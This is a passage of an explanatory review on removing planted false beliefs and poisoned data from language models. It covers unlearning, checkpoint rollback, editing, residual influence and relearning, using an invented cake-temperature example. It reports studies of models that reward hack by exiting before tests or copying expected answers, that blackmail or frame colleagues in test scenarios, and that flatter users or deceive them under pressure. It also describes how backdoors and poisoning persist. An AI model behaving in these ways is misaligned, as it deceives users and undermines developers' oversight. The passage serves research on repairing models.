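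No algorithm succeeded against every kind of poison. Continued training on clean data worked fairly well against indiscriminate poison but usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of targeted and Gaussian poison on the image model but did not help GPT-2 in the same way. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the effects of Gaussian poison when GPT-2 had a separate classifying layer, but failed against the backdoor when GPT-2 wrote its classification as text. Noisy gradient descent also lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 10%.

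Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poison moves a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. To check this, they trained simple classifiers with and without the poison and found that the weights differed much more than they did with and without random clean data.

They also suggest that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In a linear regression, the change needed to remove the poison's effect was nearly at right angles to the change that training on clean data produced. Further clean training, however long, would then leave the effect almost untouched, so an algorithm would have to use the poisoned examples themselves to remove it.

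Both checks used models far simpler than a language model, but the second explanation agrees with what Tian and Rizoiu saw when they trained models on text that didn't mention the subject of a false belief. Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma models kept giving false capitals after such training. True statements about the capitals did suppress the false answers, presumably because they directly address the same question. A recipe for cake at 350°F should likewise make the model less likely to answer "450", which a page about tax law would not do.

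The experiment is a strong reason not to assume that unlearning has worked, but it is weaker evidence about false beliefs. Two of the four kinds of poison were optimized to be hard to notice, and GPT-2 only classified reviews and was never asked about a fact.

### Tests on false and deceptive answers

More recent work applies these algorithms to false or misleading statements in larger models. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested them on misinformation in models that handle both images and text. In one setting, the researchers finetuned the models again after unlearning and then scored them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the facts it was meant to forget, where lower is better, was 8.49 with gradient ascent, 7.95 with NPO, and 8.36 with no unlearning. Only one of the five methods left the score much lower, at 4.55. These figures don't show how much each method had removed before the second round of finetuning.

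In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to remove two political narratives from four models with about 12 billion weights each. One narrative blames NATO's expansion for forcing Russia to invade Ukraine, and the other portrays the United States as exploiting Taiwan and likely to abandon it. They asked each model direct questions, collected the answers that endorsed the narrative, and trained the model to make those answers less likely, so they didn't need to find the original training documents. They used four training methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

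They saved a version of the model every ten steps and scored each one by

score = s(1 − g)²

where s is the proportional fall in answers endorsing the narrative and g is the share of all answers that were empty, repetitive or otherwise broken. If endorsements fall from 40 in 50 answers to 10, and 5 answers are broken, the score is 0.75 × 0.9², or about 0.61.

Early versions had hardly changed, and late ones often produced broken text. The best versions usually came in between. When asked direct questions, these versions endorsed the NATO narrative 74% less often, with 14% of answers broken, and the Taiwan narrative 77% less often, with 3.5% broken.

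A model could score well and still be seriously damaged. After gradient ascent, TAIDE-Gemma scored a perfect 1.0 on the Taiwan narrative in English, and its general knowledge test score barely changed. But its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on ordinary answers it should have retained rose from about 2 to 220. Gemma-12B scored 0.98 with a method that included a retain term, and its perplexity rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7.

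The training contained no replacement answers, but some models began to contradict the old narrative. After NPO, Gemma-12B answered one question about NATO by saying that Ukraine had not been joining. Makovska and Fletcher suggest that the models already contained such alternatives and that the stronger narrative had hidden them. The cake model might likewise answer 350°F if it had learned that figure from other recipes, but the developer could not count on this.

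Tang and Khanna worked with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that can answer correctly but state falsehoods under pressure. For example, an instruction to please the user leads the model to agree with a wrong answer. Each pair in the researchers' contrastive forget set consists of a false reply the model gave under pressure and a true reply it gave to the same question in a neutral setting.

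The paper compares NPO, which uses the false replies, with two methods that use the true ones. Distillation trains the model to give its neutral reply even under pressure. PACT does the same, but adds to the model's reasoning a sentence that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains the model on harmless instructions, such as one to keep a secret. The table covers two models, R1 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) and QwQ-32B.

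| Method | Deceptive answers, R1 | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, R1 | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Distillation | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

NPO left half of the deception in R1. In QwQ, it mostly removed the false statement but kept the flattery, with replies such as "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" NPO's loss doesn't specify what should replace the bad answer, so the result depended on the model. Distillation removed nearly all the deception, but the models also began to ignore legitimate instructions, which general tests of mathematics and knowledge didn't detect. PACT avoided most of that damage, though the deception came back after a few steps of training on deceptive answers.

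A developer can't apply this method directly to an implanted belief, because the cake model gives 450 degrees in neutral settings too. The developer could create the missing contrast by putting the correct temperature in the prompt, collecting the model's answers, and training the model to give those answers without the prompt. That would be another form of counter-training, and Tang and Khanna did not test it.

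These models are larger than those in most of the literature. *SoK* notes that most unlearning studies use models with 7 or 8 billion weights, while leading commercial models have far more than 32 billion.

### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training. If a checkpoint was saved before the model was trained on any of the bad documents, the developer can return to it and repeat the rest of the training without them. This removes the documents' effect as fully as retraining from scratch would, but the developer repeats only the training that came after the checkpoint.

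Rolling back therefore takes little compute when the bad data arrived late and in one batch. If the data entered in the last tenth of training, the developer repeats that tenth, the same compute budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues gave to algorithms that failed. Removing an error introduced during finetuning takes even less compute. The developer must also repeat any later stages, including the training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

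Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the first bad document saves almost no compute compared with starting over when the bad documents are scattered through pretraining. Developers normally shuffle their data, so if it contains 1,000 bad recipes, the first will come on average about 0.1% of the way through. Even if it contains only ten, the first will come on average about 9% of the way through. Going back only to the halfway point would leave the model with what it had learned from the first half of the bad recipes.

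*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) presents Model State Arithmetic, a method that uses old checkpoints to estimate how particular data affected the weights, then counteracts that effect in the finished model without repeating the training. It matched or outperformed other unlearning algorithms on several benchmarks. But it is an approximation, so unlike a rollback to a clean checkpoint, it doesn't guarantee that the effect is gone.

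| Remedy | Computing needed | Evidence that it removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All of the original training | Certain for the documents deleted, but hidden ones can teach the error again |
| Rollback | The training after the checkpoint | The same, if every bad document came later |
| Model State Arithmetic | Less than retraining | Good benchmark results, no guarantee |
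| Gradient ascent, NPO or RMU | Usually a small fraction of training | Mixed, and depends on the model and the kind of bad data |

A developer with a suitable checkpoint should normally choose rollback, because every approximate method needs extensive testing afterwards and may damage the model. For an error scattered through pretraining, the practical options are an approximate method and counter-training. Counter-training has the advantage of teaching the model the right temperature, if the developer knows it. Unlearning is more useful for an attacker's other claims, because the developer has the documents but no list of their errors. The developer can also combine the two by training the model away from the forged recipes and towards accurate ones.

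## What the belief still does after direct answers are right

Suppose the developer has trained the cake model on accurate recipes, and it now answers 350°F to every wording of the question anyone has tried. It may still write a program that heats an oven to 450°F for a sponge cake. Residual influence is any effect of a false belief that remains after the model answers direct questions correctly. It takes several forms, and a test for one can miss the others.

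| Form | What the repaired cake model might do |
|---|---|
| A conclusion that depends on the false premise | Overestimate a bakery's energy bill |
| A plan or piece of code | Preheat a smart oven to 450°F |
| An answer in another language | Give 230°C in a Hindi recipe |
| A reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer | Return to 450°F partway through a calculation |
| A disposition learned along with the belief | Keep inventing experts, as the false recipes did |

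Even after a model answers direct questions correctly, the false belief is likely to affect its other responses. This is because the claims planted by Slocum and colleagues also affected related tasks, and because editing a fact often doesn't change what a model believes about the fact's consequences.

### A bakery's energy bill

An oven loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a 70°F kitchen, that difference is 280 degrees at 350°F and 380 degrees at 450°F, so a bakery that wrongly used 450°F would spend about 36% more on keeping its ovens hot. Few people know what such a bill should be, so a wrong estimate is unlikely to draw a complaint.

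Even without knowing the right bill, the developer can describe the same bakery to the faulty model, the repaired model and a reference model, then compare their estimates. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Faulty | Repaired | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 350°F when asked | 10% | 98% | 97% |
| Oven program heats a cake above 425°F | 85% | 40% | 1% |
| Average estimate of the bakery's monthly oven bill | $1,360 | $1,240 | $1,000 |
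| Average estimate for a pizzeria | $1,400 | $1,410 | $1,400 |

The share of the error that remains is

(repaired − reference) / (faulty − reference) = (1,240 − 1,000) / (1,360 − 1,000) ≈ 0.67

By this measure, the repair removed only a third of the false belief's effect on the bill, although the direct answers look perfect. The pizzeria does need a very hot oven, so the model's estimate of its bill should not change. If the repaired model had raised that estimate too, the repair might have made the model overestimate bills in general.

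One estimate from each model would not be enough. If estimates have a standard deviation of $200, the difference between two single estimates has a standard error of about $280, which is too large to reliably detect a gap of $240. With 100 estimates from each model, the standard error falls to about $28.

The repaired model may still be calculating from 450°F, or it may have learned separately that bakeries have high bills. To find out, the developer can add "Cakes bake at 350°F" to the question. If the estimate drops to about $1,000, the model was probably calculating from the wrong temperature. But *any* added sentence might change the answer. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), inserting the correct fact into models' answers reduced the share with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. The developer should therefore also try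 "Cakes bake at 550°F". A model that calculates from the temperature should raise its estimate to about $1,700.

The question should not contain the old figure unless the developer wants to test how the model responds to it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) finds that models often leave a false premise uncorrected when it is part of a routine task, such as a request to explain why something untrue happened. A model asked to program an oven "for cakes at 450°F" may use that figure only because the user asked for it.

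### Questions that take several steps

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, tested whether an edited fact could be recovered through a series of related questions. In their main example, they used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. They had already found 100 chains of facts leading from Harry to Hogwarts, such as that he belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts. They asked about each step five times before and after the edit, and calculated how much of the chain remained:

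retention = (p′₁ × p′₂ × … × p′ₙ) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here p and p′ are how often the model gave the original answer at a step before and after the edit. Suppose the faulty cake model gives the answer that a sponge can share an oven with a pizza 90% of the time, and always gives the answer that pizza bakes at 450°F. If an edit lowers the first rate to 60% and leaves the second unchanged, the retention is 0.67.

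| Steps in the chain | Chains | Still open after the edit | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 30 | 23 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 35 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 0.40 |

The edit scored perfectly on the usual direct test, yet 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. Even when asked the direct question, the model gave the old answer in one of five attempts.

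These figures probably overstate the problem for repairing a false belief. The edit replaced a true statement about the books with a false one, so the facts that led back to Hogwarts were true and the editing method should have left them unchanged. When the false belief is about cakes, most of what the model knows about them leads to the correct temperature, 350°F. The score also combines answers to separate questions, so a chain can count as open even if the model never draws the conclusion itself.

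An edit that breaks the chains can also damage related facts. On the full benchmark of 1,406 chains, Llama's average retention was 0.13 after ROME and 0.51 after AlphaEdit. But related facts kept 69% of their original probability after ROME and 89% after AlphaEdit, so ROME seems to have broken some chains by damaging true links.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning with questions that take several steps to answer. A question might ask which continent a man's country of citizenship is on, without naming the country the model was supposed to forget. The tests used six patterns of reasoning and covered six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In elimination questions, the model has to rule out the other candidates. In backward questions, it has to infer that a cause was absent because its consequence did not happen. The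 table shows how far accuracy fell in the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a percentage of its accuracy before unlearning.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

No type of question was hardest for every method, so a developer who tests only chain questions could choose a method that does badly on elimination questions.

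The researchers then took the questions on which unlearning had seemed to work and sampled the model's answers instead of taking the most probable words. In Llama, sampling recovered 42.4% of the direct answers and 56.3% of the multi-step ones after gradient ascent, and 49.2% and 59.1% after NPO. It recovered a larger share of multi-step answers than direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method.

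Qian and colleagues compared each model with itself before unlearning, not with a reference model. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be good guesses, especially on elimination questions, where the wording narrows the choice.

### The same belief in another language

The most direct evidence about removing planted falsehoods comes from Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*. They finetuned copies of Llama 3 8B on English articles about 100 news stories, mixed with versions that contained an invented detail, such as subliminal messages in artworks at a New York museum. Each model's false articles were all in one language, which varied between models. A model trained only on the real news gave almost no false answers, so the false articles caused the other models' false answers.

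The researchers then tried unlearning, which meant training each model away from newly written versions of the false articles. When a model had learned the falsehoods in a language other than English, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions and 63% of those in other widely used languages. In some less widely used languages, false answers became more common. Unlearning in the original language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased false answers to English questions by 11%. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested.

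In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about people in four languages, tried to remove some of those facts in the same languages, and then tested the models in four others. Gemma 3 12B learned the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), its accuracy on the targeted facts fell from 100% to 83% in those languages and from 77% to 68% in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. Qwen2.5-7B forgot far more in some settings, so the result depends heavily on the model.

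A model can also give the old answer in a different language from the rest of its reply. In one case, the original model completed an English sentence with "wolves", but after unlearning its most probable word was the Spanish "lobos". A test that only searches for "wolves" would count the old answer as forgotten. Similarly, a search for "450" would miss a recipe that gives the temperature as 230°C.

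### When the reasoning brings it back

Unlearning usually targets the final answer, but many models now write a reasoning trace first. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Another model judged that 19.7% of the traces still added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or supported the right answer. Neither telling the model to skip its reasoning nor discouraging it from writing words such as "wait" reliably solved the problem.

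In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) scored answers and reasoning traces separately. They taught a model of the same size about invented authors, including the reasoning behind each answer, and then tried to remove 1% of the material. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, training the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.92 for answers but 0.08 for traces. That gap is unsurprising, because the training was not meant to change the traces. When the researchers replaced the traces with plausible reasoning that reached no conclusion, the scores were 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for traces.

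Edits can fail in a similar way. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an edited model may produce the right next word but return to the outdated fact when it reasons. *CRANE* (2026) finds that models that take images as input reject an edited fact in their reasoning when it contradicts the picture, even though the edit is correctly stored. The picture was right in that case, so the same tendency might help a true correction.

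*REDaCT* (2026) defines success for reasoning models as removing the material's influence from both the reasoning trace and the answer. For a false belief, that goal should still allow the trace to mention the old claim and reject it, as in "some sites say 450°F, but cakes bake at 350°F", since a user would want that.

A clean trace also doesn't prove that the repair worked, because models can use premises they never write down. *ACE* (2025) examined the internal activity of models answering multi-step questions and found that this activity represented an unstated intermediate subject, such as the sport a player plays. The cake model could similarly use 450°F in an energy estimate even if only the number of ovens and the price of gas appear in its trace.

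A model can also give supposedly forgotten answers when it produces no reasoning trace. When Yoon and colleagues trained their model to refuse outright, it seemed to have forgotten the authors completely after four passes through the data. But when they forced it to answer without reasoning, much of the old content returned. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes a run in which suppressing the trace raised the accuracy of the supposedly forgotten answers to the maximum.

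Developers should therefore test the model with its reasoning on and off, and treat a suspicious trace as a lead. If the trace contains 450°F, they can change that figure to 350°F and let the model continue from there. If the final estimate stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written figure.

### Shallow Beliefs

A false belief can also affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a belief about reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the task the developers intended. For example, a model that is rewarded when its program passes some tests might make the program exit before the tests run, or copy the expected answers into the code.

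Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, meaning they start to deceive users or undermine oversight in situations unrelated to coding. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model in the training system prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the bad behaviour spreads much less to other situations. Jose and Stastny asked whether changing the model's beliefs beforehand would give the same protection.

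They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these and an equal number of ordinary documents. They then gave it belief tests like those of Slocum and colleagues and asked it to judge examples of hacking. On all of these measures, the trained model was much more favourable to reward hacking than the original.

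The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems. They had made the test cases wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and the system prompt described the two hacks. By the end, the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. To measure misalignment, the researchers averaged ten scores, eight from simulated conversations and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

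The documents made the outcome worse. The four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, while five models that were not trained on them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone sharply increased blackmail. Without the blackmail scenario, learning to hack raised the original model's score from 0.265 to 0.298 and the document-trained model's from 0.298 to 0.432. The second increase is about four times as large, so the earlier shift doesn't explain the result. Mixing more ordinary text in with the documents did not remove the initial misalignment.

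A second experiment tested whether synthetic documents could influence later learning at all. About 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems that hack rewards also judge actions by their consequences. After training on them and then learning to hack rewards, the model used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Learning to hack without first training on the documents had no such effect, and the documents alone had little effect.

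Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one. Llama had presumably learned from its original training data that reward hacking goes with bad behaviour. The new documents changed what it said about hacking, but the old association still shaped what it learned from hacking. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents even strengthened that association. The sample they publish first describes reward hacking as a warning sign, then argues the opposite. A correction that keeps mentioning 450°F to reject it might also strengthen the false belief, though nobody has tested this.

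The result matters for counter-training because a repair also has to override something the model has learned. A repaired cake model could pass every test of belief, then return to the old assumptions when a customer finetunes it to plan bakery kitchens. The comparison is limited, though, because the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* opposed an association that vast amounts of ordinary text probably supported, whereas a correction to 350°F agrees with most ordinary recipes.

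Approval of reward hacking is also more like an attitude than a belief about ovens, and it may be unusually closely tied to a model's ideas of good and bad behaviour. The researchers used one model and one set of coding problems, and trained only a small set of added weights. They note that more documents, or better ones, might work.

### Leftovers with another cause

Some apparent leftovers don't come from the false belief. A model that never saw the bad recipes might overestimate a bakery's bill because it has read that commercial ovens run hot. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the original model had never read about the invented authors, yet the overlap between its responses and the correct ones was already 0.40. Training on the authors raised the overlap to 0.74. A model that scores 0.40 after unlearning might therefore retain nothing from that training.

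The repair can also cause errors. After Tian and Rizoiu corrected false capitals in a Gemma model, it made the right choice in 119 of 192 decisions, compared with 137 for a copy trained on unrelated text instead. The corrected model chose option A 169 times. As with the corrected Llama, models that had learned only true capitals failed in the same way, so the false capitals may not be the cause. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) finds that corrections supplied in the prompt can cause problems too, because a new fact inserted partway through a multi-step answer can disrupt the model's plan for the remaining steps.

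Other remaining effects of the false belief are harmless. A model that retains the information that some websites recommended 450°F can warn a user about that advice. An inflated energy estimate could matter a great deal in a loan application but hardly at all in a short story about a baker.

To identify the cause of an error, the developer should give the same task to the reference model. If the reference model makes the error just as often, the false documents did not cause it, and removing more of their influence won't help. If only the repaired model makes the error, the developer can put a copy of the reference model through the same repair. If the copy then makes the error too, the repair probably caused it. If the copy still gets the task right, the old belief is the most likely cause.

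## How a removed belief can return

Relearning happens when later training brings back a removed belief, intentionally or not. For example, a model corrected about the baking temperature for cake might answer 350°F in every test before release, then recommend 450°F again a few months later.

Three kinds of later training can bring back a removed belief. Someone can train the model on the removed material itself. A customer can finetune it on harmless text that resembles that material in subject or wording. The developer can also update it with new web pages, some of which still repeat the false claim. Compressing the model's weights can also bring a belief back, without any training.

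### Training on the removed material

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured how little training it takes to restore knowledge that a model seems to have lost. They used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.4% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

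One study compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with preference training (DPO) that taught the model to refuse. It then finetuned the treated models on a handful of examples, some from the forget set and others from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology.

| Method | After treatment | After 5 forget examples | After 10 retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
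| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Five examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues accept that any model can relearn what someone teaches it, but the speed of the recovery suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

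A stricter test shows whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes how researchers divide the forget set into two parts, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on one part and test it on the other. It cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%. For the cake model, a developer could remove false claims about temperature, butter and vanilla, then retrain the model on only the butter and vanilla claims. If the model gave 450 as the temperature again, it could not have learned that from the retraining documents.

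Removed knowledge can still return after unlearning with newer methods. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) stops training against a word once the model is uncertain enough about it, which limits damage to other knowledge. The method stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on news articles, while the strongest competing method collapsed. But a single pass of finetuning on the text the model was meant to forget weakened the forgetting, as it did for PDU, a rival method. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less recovery when unlearning updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately.

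### Harmless text with familiar wording

The ten retain examples in Łucki's experiment contained none of the hazardous knowledge. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, and found a limit to this effect. Misdirection with a random direction, as in RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP from 54.4% to 25.6%. Finetuning on a few forget-set or related examples restored accuracy almost to the original level, but finetuning on irrelevant examples did not.

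The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Łucki and colleagues call their ten examples unrelated because the examples do not overlap with the forget set, but general biology is still much closer to hazardous biology than a random web page is.

Training on similarly worded text may bring back a removed belief more readily than training on the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started with a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether further training would bring back those ten authors' full names. They trained some models on other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and others on questions asking for different authors' full names, worded much like the forgotten questions.

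Training on similarly worded questions about different authors brought back far more than training on birthplaces and similar facts. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions restored the forgotten names within a few updates. The text about birthplaces and similar facts restored nothing, even though it could contain those names.

The researchers measured the resemblance between two sentences as

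similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Bake a cake at 450°F" and "Bake a loaf at 425°F" are each 20 characters long and differ by six edits, so their similarity is 0.7. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the other facts about the same authors.

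Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to a phrase that the forgotten answers shared. Every answer began with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author", and unlearning lowered the probability of those words more than the probability of the names. Later training on the same phrase made it likely again, and the model went back to producing the names. If a repair of the cake model mostly suppressed "Preheat the oven to", training on a customer's bread recipes could restore both the phrase and the old number.

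An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had attributed the return of removed answers to the subject of the retraining text rather than its wording. However, its sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test, Latin filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did. But the similarity scores in BLUR all lay between about 0.18 and 0.23, so wording explains these results less convincingly than those about invented authors.

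### Routine updates

The false recipes remain online after the repair, so the next round of data collection can pick them up again. The belief may then return suddenly, as false answers suddenly took over in the models Churina and colleagues trained.

An update can also erase a correction even when its training data doesn't mention the false claim. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then finetuned them on ordinary reasoning questions, in 254 configurations. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 93.2% of questions from the zsRE set, but only 50.5% after finetuning with LoRA. On CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the original in 99.1% of cases before finetuning and 52.4% afterwards, so the original answer was more probable again in almost half of them. GPT-J kept nearly all of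 its CounterFact edits in the same test.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite AlphaEdit's changes because those changes lie in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Finetuning also undid some edits without changing the edited layers. With 100 edits in Llama 2, finetuning only the other layers reduced the edits' success rate from 96% to 72%, whereas it was 98% after finetuning every layer.

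When a model loses an edit, it may give a new answer instead of returning to the old one. One edit changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after finetuning the model answered "London". Similarly, a model corrected for the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F might lose the correction and say 375°F, which a search for "450" would miss.

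A false belief can still affect a model's answers when the model rarely repeats the original claim. As Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false posts about arson arrests, the number of replies giving the exact false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the models wrongly said that the number of people charged was above a fixed threshold in 86 of 96 cases, up from 78. Models trained on neutral text made the same mistake in 68 cases, so the posts explain only some of these errors. Someone checking whether the cake belief has returned should therefore look for unusually high oven temperatures as well as the original number.

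### Rounding the weights

Companies often reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. A four-bit format has only 16 codes for a weight, so software rounds each weight to the nearest available value.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can cancel a repair that changed them only slightly. *QUAIL* (2026), which studies unlearning for misinformation, explains that the old and new values of a weight can round to the same number. For example, if the available values are 0.001 apart and a repair changes a weight from 0.4203 to 0.4201, both round to 0.420. If this happens to most of the weights, compressing the repaired model gives almost the same result as compressing the faulty one.

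*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while four-bit compression rounds weights to values about 0.00084 apart. A change that small would alter the rounded value of only about one weight in 840. After compression, forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method the paper tested, with scores rising by 0.06 to 0.07.

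Other methods have been better at keeping removed knowledge from returning after compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, though the four-bit models lost some general ability. In tests of *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised the score for supposedly forgotten knowledge by 9.4 points on news articles but lowered it by 5.4 points on books.

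Large changes to a few weights should survive rounding better than tiny changes to all of them, and *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes a method based on this principle. Model editing also concentrates its changes in a few layers, so an edit may survive compression better than gradual unlearning. This is an inference, because these papers tested compression after unlearning, not after correcting a false belief.

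### What the speed of return reveals

A quick return suggests that the belief was still in the weights, but the speed means little unless it is compared with how quickly a model that never held the belief learns it. Slocum and colleagues needed only a few thousand documents to plant a plausible falsehood in such a model.

The developer can compare the faulty model, the repaired model and a reference model by giving all three the same further training, with the same false documents in the same order. The invented figures below show how often each model gives the false answer before and after training on 30 documents.

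| Model | Cake at 450°F: before | Cake: after | Rare drug at 500 mg: before | Drug: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Repaired | 2% | 60% | 2% | 58% |
| Reference | 3% | 6% | 5% | 55% |

Both false beliefs return at about the same speed in the repaired model. To find how much of that return comes from the old training, the developer can apply the ratio used for the bakery's energy bill to the figures after the 30 documents. For the cake, this is (60 − 6) / (85 − 6), or about 0.68. The reference model has learned many ordinary recipes and barely shifts toward 450°F, so the repaired model must have kept something that made that temperature easy to relearn. For the drug, the ratio is (58 − 55) / (86 − 55), or about 0.10. The reference model learns the wrong dose almost as quickly as the repaired model because nothing it learned earlier contradicts that dose.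 The drug belief's rapid return is therefore not evidence of a shallow repair, but it does show that the drug answer needs protection.

The amount of further training has to be small. After thousands of false documents, all three models might give the false answer 90% of the time, and the differences between them would disappear. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can rise and fall as training continues, so a single measurement may mislead. The developer should measure recovery at several points and repeat the test with the documents in different orders.

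Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether removed backdoors return in image classifiers. They planted backdoors, removed them with several methods and retrained the models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. Attack success rates rose back to about 82% and 85% in models treated with two of the best removal methods, but stayed low in a model that had never contained the backdoor.

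*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text. Models repaired with older methods regained the backdoor after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The paper's method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, slowed the return considerably. But the paper did not test a model that had never contained the backdoor for comparison, so it does not show how close the new method came to full removal.

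A slow return can mean that the repair damaged the model's general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after unlearning with RMU and 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other treated models regained little because their general abilities had already collapsed. To check for this, the developer can teach all three models an unrelated invented fact. If the repaired model learns that fact slowly too, its resistance to the old belief probably comes from damage.

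Some of what speeds relearning may be harmless, such as a memory that certain websites recommend 450°F. Relearning tests measure how easily a belief can come back. To find out whether it still affects answers, the developer has to test the model separately, before any further training.

### When the returning belief is false

Most of these experiments restore knowledge that is true, or a backdoor that nothing in the ordinary data contradicts. The hazardous facts in WMDP fit with general biology, so training on biology may strengthen related knowledge and help the hazardous facts return. Accurate baking text supports 350°F, so training on it would work against the cake model's false belief. Training on related harmless text should therefore be less likely to undo the cake model's correction than to restore hazardous biology that a model has unlearned.

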